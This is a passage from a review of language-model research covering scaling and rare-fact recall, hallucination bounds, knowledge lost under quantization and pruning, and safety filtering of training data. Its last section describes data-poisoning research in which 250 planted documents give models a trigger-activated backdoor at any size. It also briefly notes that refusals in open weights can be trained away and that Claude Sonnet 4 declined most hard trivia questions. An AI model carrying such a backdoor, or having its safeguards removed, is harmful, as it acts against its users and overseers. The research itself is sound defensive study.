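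Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and then fitted accuracy against the logarithm of size for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Tier | Landmark that defines it | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 points |
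| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

Accuracy averaged over the seven tiers rises by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. This average is nearly a straight line, even though each tier follows an S-shaped curve. Similarly, a smooth loss curve can form from tokens that a model learns at different times.

Li's method largely determines that slope. By construction, the smallest landmark model answers the first tier (one seventh of the test) and the trillion-parameter one answers the first five (five sevenths). A line through those two points rises by 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Different landmarks would have given a different slope. The fit is more informative than the slope, because models from 19 developers fall close to a single line, with size explaining 91 percent of the variation.

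These gains are much easier to see than the matching change in average loss. Under the Chinchilla constants, increasing both model size and training text tenfold takes a hundred times the compute and, starting from 10^24 operations, lowers the predicted loss from about 1.92 to 1.81 nats.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters on each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in accuracy, while the number used per token explained 41 percent. Two models that use about the same amount of compute per token can therefore recall very different numbers of facts.

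### Do newer models know more?

Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, accuracy on the questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Researchers have estimated that models' general capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If recall of rare facts had improved at that rate, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

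The interval is consistent with modest progress. Its upper end is equivalent to multiplying a model's parameter count by about 1.8 each year, while doubling every 3.5 months would be equivalent to multiplying it by nearly 11.

Refusals could hide some improvement, because Li gave no credit for them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent, and Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower. The trend excluded both because they are closed models, but newer open models may also have become more cautious.

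Other abilities now require far fewer parameters. Among models of equal size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, they rose by only 0.03 points a month, although Li's estimate is based on published scores for only ten models.

A likely reason is that skills can be reused. One method can solve many equations, but knowing when one museum opened doesn't help with any other. If a museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). Earlier studies estimate that models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could then store at most 220 to 400 million such dates, and only if it stored nothing else. Better training might help a model use more of this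 capacity, but it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store an unpredictable date.

A new small model can therefore match an older, larger one on a reasoning test but recall far fewer rare facts. Based on Li's slope, a model with a tenth of the parameters would score about 16 points lower on the recall test.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined the first version of Li's study. Li's finding of no progress at equal size held up when they allowed for differences between developers and model families, and when they changed the scoring, but the size estimates for closed models did not. Correcting the scoring and removing doubtful questions lowered the estimates for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5.

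### Which mentions count

Even a famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of web pages may mention a well-known bridge, but only a few say when it opened. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded. For the least prominent, models gave the right name 30 percent of the time and the right year 26 percent of the time. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73 percent of the time and the right year 47 percent of the time.

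Citation counts and a related measure of academic influence together explained only about 35 percent of the variation in how many models recognised a computer scientist. Models recognised people with common East Asian surnames about half as often as people with unusual names and similar citation counts. Many models could recognise even a researcher with fewer than 500 citations if their name was associated with popular software.

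Recall also depends on how a question names its subject. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the same person or thing. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly said David Guetta was a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, switching between a standard and an alternative name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 percent of cases. Accuracy depended both on how common the name used was and on how often the person or thing appeared under any name.

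Testing a model once on each subject, under the subject's best-known name, will therefore probably overestimate how reliably the model recalls the fact. A topic's frequency is also a poor proxy for the frequency of the specific fact, which is another reason to treat the factor of 1,650 with caution.

### Why facts seen once set a floor

No model, however large, can recall a birthday that never appeared in its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found a way to estimate how many errors this causes.

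Suppose that the training data contain N statements of people's birthdays, and that a fraction p of all such statements concern a particular person. In new text from the same sources, the expected share of birthday statements about people the model has never seen is the same sum as the expected error of Hutter's lookup table:

Σ p(1 − p)^N

We can estimate the share of new statements that will concern people missing from the training data by using the people who appear in it exactly once. If p is the probability that a statement concerns a given person and N is the number of training statements, the expected share of training statements about people who appear once is Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1). This is almost the same as the expected share of new statements about missing people, Σ p(1 − p)^N, which can't be counted directly. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

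If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people who appear only once, about 20 percent of those in new text will be about people the model has never seen. A model trained to minimise average loss learns to imitate text in which people state birthdays confidently, so it will give dates for these people too. With 365 possible dates, nearly all of its answers for them will be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and conclude that a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

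The full bound appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the seen-once share and E is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the data in one particular respect. Training on average loss tends to keep it small.

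With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is only about 8 percent for a million training statements and about 18 percent for 100 million, so the simple rule of 20 percent is accurate only with a lot of data.

The errors in the lower bound come from facts the model never saw. The number of facts seen exactly once only indicates how many unseen facts there are, so the bound doesn't imply that models get the seen-once facts wrong. In the theory, an ideal learner remembers everything it has seen even once, and its error rate comes very close to the bound. Real models also forget or confuse many facts they have seen several times, so their error rate can be much higher.

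For example, Kalai and Vempala point out that most scholarly article titles probably appear many times in a large training dataset, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet the checking service could fully verify only 30 percent of the references from Llama 3.1 8B. Limited capacity and weak signals explain those errors better than a lack of data does.

The argument also assumes that facts follow no pattern, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for, for example, the nationality of someone with a distinctive surname. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the original bound becomes uninformative when the training data are too large compared with the number of plausible unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how likely each fact is. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the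 strength of the link between seen-once facts and errors varied considerably between models and datasets.

Miao and Kearns also reduced errors by making models overconfident about facts they had learned well, which left less probability for invented ones. Better calibration would have improved the models' average loss, but here it would also have produced more false statements.

A model can avoid the floor by answering "I don't know." Developers can train models to do this after pretraining, but tests that count only correct answers discourage it. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, even though it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

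### How slowly the unseen share shrinks

More training data would lower the floor, but perhaps very slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a formula for items whose frequencies follow a power law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^(−α). After m examples, the expected seen-once share is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

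This is the same exponent as the reducible loss has in the quantization model, because both quantities measure what remains to be learned. The table applies the formula to three measured values of α. The first and last, from Cao and colleagues, describe how often words or symbols occur. The middle one, from Smith and colleagues, describes how often research concepts occur in OpenAlex.

| Items | α | Fall in the seen-once share with ten times the data | Extra data needed to halve it |
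|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in short stories | 1.11 | 21% | About 870 times |
| Research concepts | 1.23 | 35% | About 40 times |
| Tokens in programming solutions | 1.5 | 54% | 8 times |

If birthdays followed the same pattern as research concepts, ten times as much data would lower a floor of 20 percent to about 13 percent. Few developers could collect that much, though, because high-quality web text is limited.

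The formula assumes that there are always more rare items to discover, which isn't true of a small, closed set of facts such as country capitals. Country capitals all appear many times in training data, so their seen-once share is practically zero and pretrained models rarely get them wrong.

Cao and colleagues also tested their idea on long generated text, where a model's uncertainty about the next token tends to grow beyond its average loss on human text. They suggest this happens when the model produces something rare in its training data and then has to continue from it. If so, the gap should shrink slowly with scale for ordinary text and faster for code.

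Results from models with up to 72 billion parameters roughly matched the theory. A model ten times larger had a mismatch about 11 percent smaller on stories and Wikipedia articles and about 50 percent smaller on code. This is modest support because the experiment used only three datasets, and it didn't measure factual errors.

### Looking facts up

Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made its accuracy depend less on how often the facts had appeared in training. A chatbot that can search a library catalogue doesn't need trillions of extra parameters to list papers on rural school dropout, because it can copy the details. Smith and colleagues recommend this approach for the rarest topics. Their study and Li's both measure what models recall unaided, so the error rates they report overstate the risk for someone using a chatbot that searches well.

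OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, whatever the model's size or tools, because some questions have no available answer. Many people's birthdays, for instance, are not published anywhere, so a model can't find them by searching.

Reference sources can also be unreliable about obscure subjects. Li checked little-known entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, against other web sources. About 95 percent of the founding years were right, but only 25 percent of the company headquarters were. Many of the listed headquarters were out of date. The samples were small, but a model that copied such entries would repeat their errors. OpenAlex also credited some computer scientists with the work of people in other fields who shared their names.

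A model must also recognise when to search. Suppose someone asks for the usual dose of a common medicine that has a rare interaction with another medicine they take. A model that recalls the interaction can look up the details, but one that never learned about it may find the usual dose and report it correctly without searching for the warning.

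## What compression removes while perplexity barely moves

Developers often compress a finished model so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Distillation, described earlier, trains a new model. Quantization and pruning alter the existing one, and developers usually accept or reject the altered model based on how much its perplexity has risen.

Quantization, which is unrelated to the quantization model of scaling laws, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Many open models use 16 bits per number. A typical 4-bit method allows 15 evenly spaced values, from −7 to 7 times a step size, and sets the step so that the largest number in a group just fits. If the largest number is 14, the step is 2, so 5.3 becomes 6 and 0.8 becomes 0. Developers can round just the weights, which make up most of the model's parameters, or also the activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while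 it processes text.

Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole layers. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a widely used alternative, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the activations it acts on and removes the weights with the smallest products.

Perplexity is a convenient test for both because it needs only a standard text, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2, and no questions or graders. Earlier work on image classifiers had already raised the worry that a good average can hide selective damage. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that compressed classifiers had about the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved quite differently on a small, under-represented set of images.

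### Which answers a model loses

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested this on four language models. They rounded the models' activations to 4 bits, using the settings that gave the lowest perplexity, and asked each model 2,000 trivia questions without any reference text. The table shows the results for the half of the questions that came from the TriviaQA dataset.

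| Model | Perplexity | Rise in average loss (nats) | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 0.07 | 56.2% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 0.15 | 35.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 | 0.09 | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 0.06 | 53.4% → 45.9% |

Across both question sets, accuracy fell by 10 to 23 percent of its original value, while perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that perplexity understates the damage. But percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy are not directly comparable, and even the 6 percent rise in perplexity, which is about 0.06 nats of loss, isn't trivial. Under the Chinchilla constants, a tenfold increase in computation at 10^24 operations lowers loss by about the same amount.

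A comparison with random noise shows more convincingly that two damaged versions of one model can have nearly equal perplexities but very different amounts of knowledge. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of the 2,000 questions correctly. With 4-bit activations and untuned settings, its perplexity was 8.84 and it lost 227 of those correct answers. Replacing the rounding errors with random noise of the same overall strength gave almost the same perplexity, 8.94, but the model lost 506 of them.

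Perplexity still ranked the settings well. In 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings of the same model, the one with higher perplexity also lost more trivia answers. The ranking was less reliable when the researchers left out a step called rotation, which mixes the activations before rounding. Without it, a few huge activations make the step size so large that most of the others round to zero. An unrotated version of Qwen3-1.7B had only slightly higher perplexity than a rotated one (14.98 against 14.19), but its TriviaQA accuracy was 11 points lower.

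To find out which facts the models lost, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three models could answer each question at full precision. With the best 4-bit settings, each model lost 43 to 51 percent of its correct answers to questions that no other model could answer. Three of the models lost only 6 to 9 percent of their correct answers to questions that all the others could answer. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19 percent of these, and there were only 18 questions that it alone could answer.

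To test whether the models lost the answers no other model knew because they were less sure of them, the researchers measured how much probability each full-precision model gave to the right answer and compared questions on which the models were about equally confident. At every level of confidence, the models lost 38 to 56 percent of the answers no other model knew and 9 to 12 percent of those all the others knew. In a statistical model that included both confidence and the number of other models that knew an answer, each additional model roughly halved the odds of losing it, and confidence made little further difference.

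This is good evidence that compression removes some facts much more easily than others. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because the researchers didn't count how often the facts appeared in training data. An answer that only one of four models gets right is also more likely than others to be a lucky guess, and almost any disturbance could change such a guess. The comparison at equal confidence reduces this problem but may not remove it.

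### Rare words that models can use but not define

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, measured rarity directly, by how often words appear in English. They tested 27 openly available models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, in compressed versions people download to run on their own computers. The most heavily compressed versions used about 2.6 bits per weight. For each of 429 rare words, such as "pusillanimous", they asked a model to write sentences containing the word and, separately, to define it.

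At full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The most compressed version answered that it wasn't an English word, but wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe" when asked to use it in a sentence. Across the whole list, the model's success at including the words fell by 2 percent, while its correct definitions fell by 44 percent. Including a word is much easier because the prompt supplies it, and Singh and colleagues did not check whether the sentences used the words correctly.

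They therefore also asked for definitions of 100 common words. The number Granite defined correctly fell by 12 percent, which could have been chance. Correct definitions fell more for rare words than for common ones in all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Of the rare words Granite could originally define, it lost 57 percent of the rarest third and 37 percent of the least rare third.

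Perplexity rose substantially at this level of compression, but by amounts that were a poor guide to the number of definitions lost:

| Model, most compressed version | Rise in perplexity | Change in correct definitions of rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | −4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 48% | −44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, version from Unsloth | 94% | −44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145% | −67% |
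| Llama-3.2-1B, version from Ollama | 158% | −61% |

Across nine such versions, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. As in the trivia study, ranking the versions by perplexity largely put them in the right order. But when perplexity rose by about 45 percent, a model could have lost almost none of its rare vocabulary or nearly half of it.

Most models with at least 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions, although three compressed files were too damaged to be of any use. The standard 4-bit files of models with 1 billion parameters or more showed almost no damage. Granite-4.0-H-7B did well even though it uses only about 1 billion of its parameters on each token, which suggests that total size protects rare knowledge. This agrees with Li's finding that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters. Vocabulary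 size did not predict the damage.

### Damage to internal features

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) studied how quantization affects the internal features of two small models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same text and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

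With 7-bit weights, the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B improved by almost 6 percent, but 19 percent of its features did not survive. With 6-bit weights, perplexity was 4 percent worse by one method and 3 percent better by another, and only 51 percent of features survived. The other 49 percent all kept a correlation of at least 0.5, so quantization had blurred them rather than destroyed them. Duan did not test whether the blurring affected the model's abilities.

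The perplexities are suspicious. The uncompressed Gemma-2-2B scored 459 by one method and 46 by the other, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of text. They put a special start-of-text token before each passage, and leaving it out might explain part of the gap. An improvement from such a poor starting point is weak evidence about a model that works normally.

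In Duan's results, the best single predictor of whether a feature survived compression was the strength of its peak response. After allowing for that strength, rarer features survived at least as well as common ones, so the results don't show that compression damages rare features most.

### When facts about popular subjects suffer more

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained what looks like the opposite of the trivia result. They compressed three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using several quantization and pruning methods, and tested them on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They divided the questions into three equal groups by page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, calling the most viewed third the head and the least viewed third the tail.

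Retention is a group's accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before. The tail had higher retention than the head in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, and in 82 of 105 on a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail. The head was still usually the most accurate group after compression.

Even mild compression caused large losses. With 4-bit weights or after removing 5 percent of the layers, for example, models failed on 22 to 35 percent of the PopQA questions they had previously answered correctly. They often remained fairly confident in the new answers, so a user would have little warning.

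In the same study, one 3-bit model's overall score on a test of gender stereotypes about jobs hardly changed because two opposite shifts cancelled out. The model chose the stereotypical answer about 6 percentage points more often in sentences with male pronouns and about 4 points less often in those with female pronouns.

### Points lost and shares lost

One set of results can support opposite headlines if people measure the loss differently. In these invented results, a model answers questions about common and rare facts:

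| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Fraction of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 80% | 68% | 12 | 15% |
| Rare facts | 20% | 14% | 6 | 30% |

Compression lowers accuracy on common facts by twice as many percentage points as on rare facts, but accuracy on rare facts falls by twice as much relative to its original level. The drop in percentage points is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions. The relative drop is more useful for finding out what kind of knowledge a compressed model has lost.

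Losses measured in percentage points are especially misleading when starting accuracy is low. A group that starts at 20 percent can't lose more than 20 points, however badly compression damages the model's knowledge of it. Including facts that a model never knew can also hide a real pattern. Singh and colleagues found a statistically significant link between rarity and damage in six small models when they counted only the rare words a model could originally define, but in only two when they counted all 429.

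However, this doesn't resolve the dispute. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured losses relative to what a model originally got right, as did Wu and colleagues, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions.

Retention also counts questions that a model gets right only after compression. The tail has more wrong answers that could become right by luck, which could raise its retention. But Wu and colleagues counted lost answers separately. After they removed 5 percent of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, it lost 19 percent of its correct answers in the tail and 38 to 40 percent in the other two groups, so new correct answers can't fully explain the tail's higher retention.

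### Two definitions of a rare fact

The most likely explanation is that the two studies sorted questions differently. Wu and colleagues sorted them by how popular the subject was, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu sorted them by how many other models answered correctly. A popular subject can have obscure facts, like the bridge's opening date mentioned earlier. Questions about an obscure subject can also be easy. If a question asks for a little-known person's occupation, "politician" will often be right, and several models might give that answer without having learned anything about the person.

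Suppose a model correctly answers 160 of 1,000 questions about obscure subjects and 460 of 1,000 about popular ones, which is probably close to how Llama-3.1-8B did on the tail and head of PopQA. Suppose also that compression removes 10 percent of the correct answers that other models also give and 50 percent of those that no other model gives, with the same rates for obscure and popular subjects.

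| Correct answers before compression | Other models also know | No other model knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure subjects | 140, of which 14 lost | 20, of which 10 lost | 24 of 160 lost (15%) |
| Popular subjects | 260, of which 26 lost | 200, of which 100 lost | 126 of 460 lost (27%) |
| All subjects | 40 of 400 lost (10%) | 110 of 220 lost (50%) | 150 of 620 lost (24%) |

Compression does more damage to knowledge of popular subjects (right-hand column), yet most of the facts it removes are little-known (bottom row). Both statements correctly describe the same 150 lost answers.

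These numbers are invented, but guessing affects real tests in the same way. Llama-3.2-3B started with about 56 percent accuracy on both TriviaQA and MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier. With tuned 4-bit activations, it lost 10 percent of its TriviaQA accuracy but only 5 percent of its MMLU accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Subtracting those 25 points from the scores before and after compression raises the MMLU loss to 9 percent, almost the same as on TriviaQA. The same correction removes most of the difference for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, but not for Qwen3-4B. Guessing is also a reason for caution about *UniComp* (2026), which reports that quantized models kept over 97 percent of their scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

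### Different methods and sizes

The studies also compressed different models in different ways. Wu and colleagues found the largest tail advantages with pruning. When they deleted half of the weights in a regular pattern, tail retention was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than overall retention. With three common methods of 4-bit quantization, every group stayed within about 5 points of overall retention. Their results for ordinary 4-bit weights are therefore closer to showing no great difference between groups than to showing that the head loses most.

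Model size matters too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, found that quantization usually reduced factual recall modestly, and by more in the smaller models of a family. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of that work, losses were also larger for kinds of fact that the full-precision model recalled less accurately. Singh and colleagues suggest that their results don't conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, because word frequency is not the same as a subject's popularity and models with 8 to 9 billion parameters were robust in both kinds of test they ran. That explains why larger models might show little damage to rare words, but not why the tail did better than the head on PopQA.

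Method and size probably explain some of the disagreement, but how the items were sorted seems to matter more. With 4-bit quantization alone, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a difference of roughly fivefold or more between little-known and widely known answers in three of their models. The differences between popularity groups under 4-bit weights were small by comparison.

Researchers could check this by sorting one compressed model's PopQA answers in both ways. They could also replace each subject with an invented name and discard the questions that the original model still answered correctly, since it was probably guessing. If the tail's advantage then disappeared, guessing would explain it, but if it remained, facts about obscure subjects would survive compression better than most theories of rare knowledge predict. The results so far support testing small compressed models on rare facts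 and words, but they don't establish that compression always harms the least popular subjects most.

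## Small slices of training data that change behaviour but not the average

Like compressing a finished model, making small changes to the training data can greatly change what a model does with some inputs while hardly changing its average loss. Developers can take a subject out, outsiders can slip documents in, and text written by models can gradually replace text written by people.

### Taking a subject out

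Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals. Some developers therefore filter text about dangerous subjects out of the training data so that the model never learns them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how well this works. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge, especially biology.

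The study compared document filtering with token filtering. Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering labels each token separately, so it can remove a few medical phrases from an article about something else. The strongest form of token filtering, called token removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder and excludes that position from the training loss.

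Filtering whole documents was imprecise. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token, so document filtering left a lot of medical text in the data.

### Measuring the compute slowdown

It is hard to tell from a rise in medical loss alone how much ability a model has lost. Rathi and Radford therefore converted the rise into an amount of compute:

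1. They trained models of increasing size on unfiltered text and plotted medical loss against compute, with both on logarithmic scales.
2. They trained a model on filtered text, using compute C_f, and measured its medical loss.
3. From the unfiltered curve, they read off C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would have had the same medical loss.
4. They compared the two amounts. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

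A slowdown of 100 means that a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly as the square of the number of parameters. After document filtering, the largest model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and after token removal it was equivalent to one with about 22 million.

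That is smaller than the smallest model in the main series, which had 61 million parameters and used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered curve beyond the measured models. "Roughly a thousand or more" is a safer estimate, and is still far above 30.

The slowdown also grew with scale. Suppose that medical loss is k_b C^(−α_b) without filtering and k_f C^(−α_f) with it. Setting the two losses equal gives

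C_f / C_b = (k_f / k_b)^(1/α_b) × C_f^(1 − α_f/α_b)

Filtering made the medical loss fall more slowly with compute, so α_f was smaller than α_b and the last factor grew. If α_f were half of α_b, ten times the compute would make the slowdown about 3.2 times as large. Relative scaling laws compare losses at equal compute, while this method compares compute at equal loss.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that expressing differences as slowdowns makes them look large. If α_b were 0.1, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 1.4 times that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 2.4 times as high.

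Other tests confirmed that the models had lost medical ability. Models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

### What a filter misses

Medicine makes up enough of this training data that removing it would have noticeably raised an average loss that included medical text. A truly dangerous subject might make up only 0.001 percent of the text. A 3-nat rise in the loss on that subject would then raise the average by 0.00003 nats.

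The text a filter misses has a disproportionately large effect. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training.

The quantization model gives a rough idea of why. In this model, reducible loss falls as D^(−0.194), where D is the amount of data. If we apply this to one subject and ignore any help from other text, removing 90 percent of the subject's data raises its reducible loss by 56 percent, and removing 99 percent raises it by 144 percent. More than half of the 144 percent increase therefore comes from the final 9 percent of the data removed.

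Filtering also held up fairly well against deliberate retraining. Restoring the largest model's medical loss took about 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove a subject from a finished model.

### Kimi's hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

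| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing cyberattack material from the training data doubled the model's failure rate at hacking tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

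This effect is much weaker than the one Rathi and Radford found, although a score on hacking tasks and a compute slowdown aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that the filtering came after K3 had already learned from its original data, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks.

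Those coding tasks are probably the other reason, because someone who can find and fix a subtle bug in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Medical exams depend more on specific facts, which a model can't easily work out from other subjects. Filtering is therefore likely to work better on isolated knowledge than on skills that overlap with useful ones.

### An objection to filtering

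Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute, the best data filter is no filter. They studied quality filters, which developers use to discard repetitive, garbled or otherwise poor web pages in the hope of lowering the loss on good text.

Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often for many passes. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version.

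Larger samples needed more compute before filtering stopped helping. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered data would start to beat using one standard filter at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs, so quality filters should remain useful for some time.

Their result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because the two kinds of filter have different aims. A quality filter fails if it doesn't lower the loss on good text. A safety filter is meant to raise the loss on a dangerous subject, and its developers may accept a slightly worse average to achieve that.

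If anything, the result suggests that safety filtering could get harder. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models benefited even from extra documents whose words were in random order. Such models might also learn from the small amounts of dangerous text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective with scale, but they acknowledge this trend could reverse in much larger models.

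The shuffled documents also had a drawback that the average hid. Adding twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text lowered a model's average loss, but the advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the words will be in order.

One of the filters keeps only English documents, which make up 28 percent of the sample. The researchers tested the models on English text, so these losses probably greatly understate how much the filter harms performance for speakers of other languages, including rare ones.

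Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful than junk, but found few. Among Common Crawl documents related to exam questions on four subjects, those that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring for facts that many people write about, but less so where the rest of the training data contains nothing to counteract a small number of harmful documents.

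### Poisoned documents: number matters more than share

Data poisoning means deliberately adding documents to a model's training data to change its behaviour. The change can be a backdoor, which has an effect only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, to find out how many it takes to create a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger.

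With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% |

The success of an attack depends on the number of documents the attacker inserts rather than their share of the training data, so a larger dataset offers little protection and gives attackers more places to hide the same 250 documents. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Under that assumption, attacks would become less practical as datasets grew.

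A plausible explanation is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model almost nothing about what should follow the trigger and barely weakens what the model learned from the poisoned documents. The threshold of examples per pattern in the quantization model works the same way. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

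They found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on data with a different backdoor, varying the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The attack was also less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batch.

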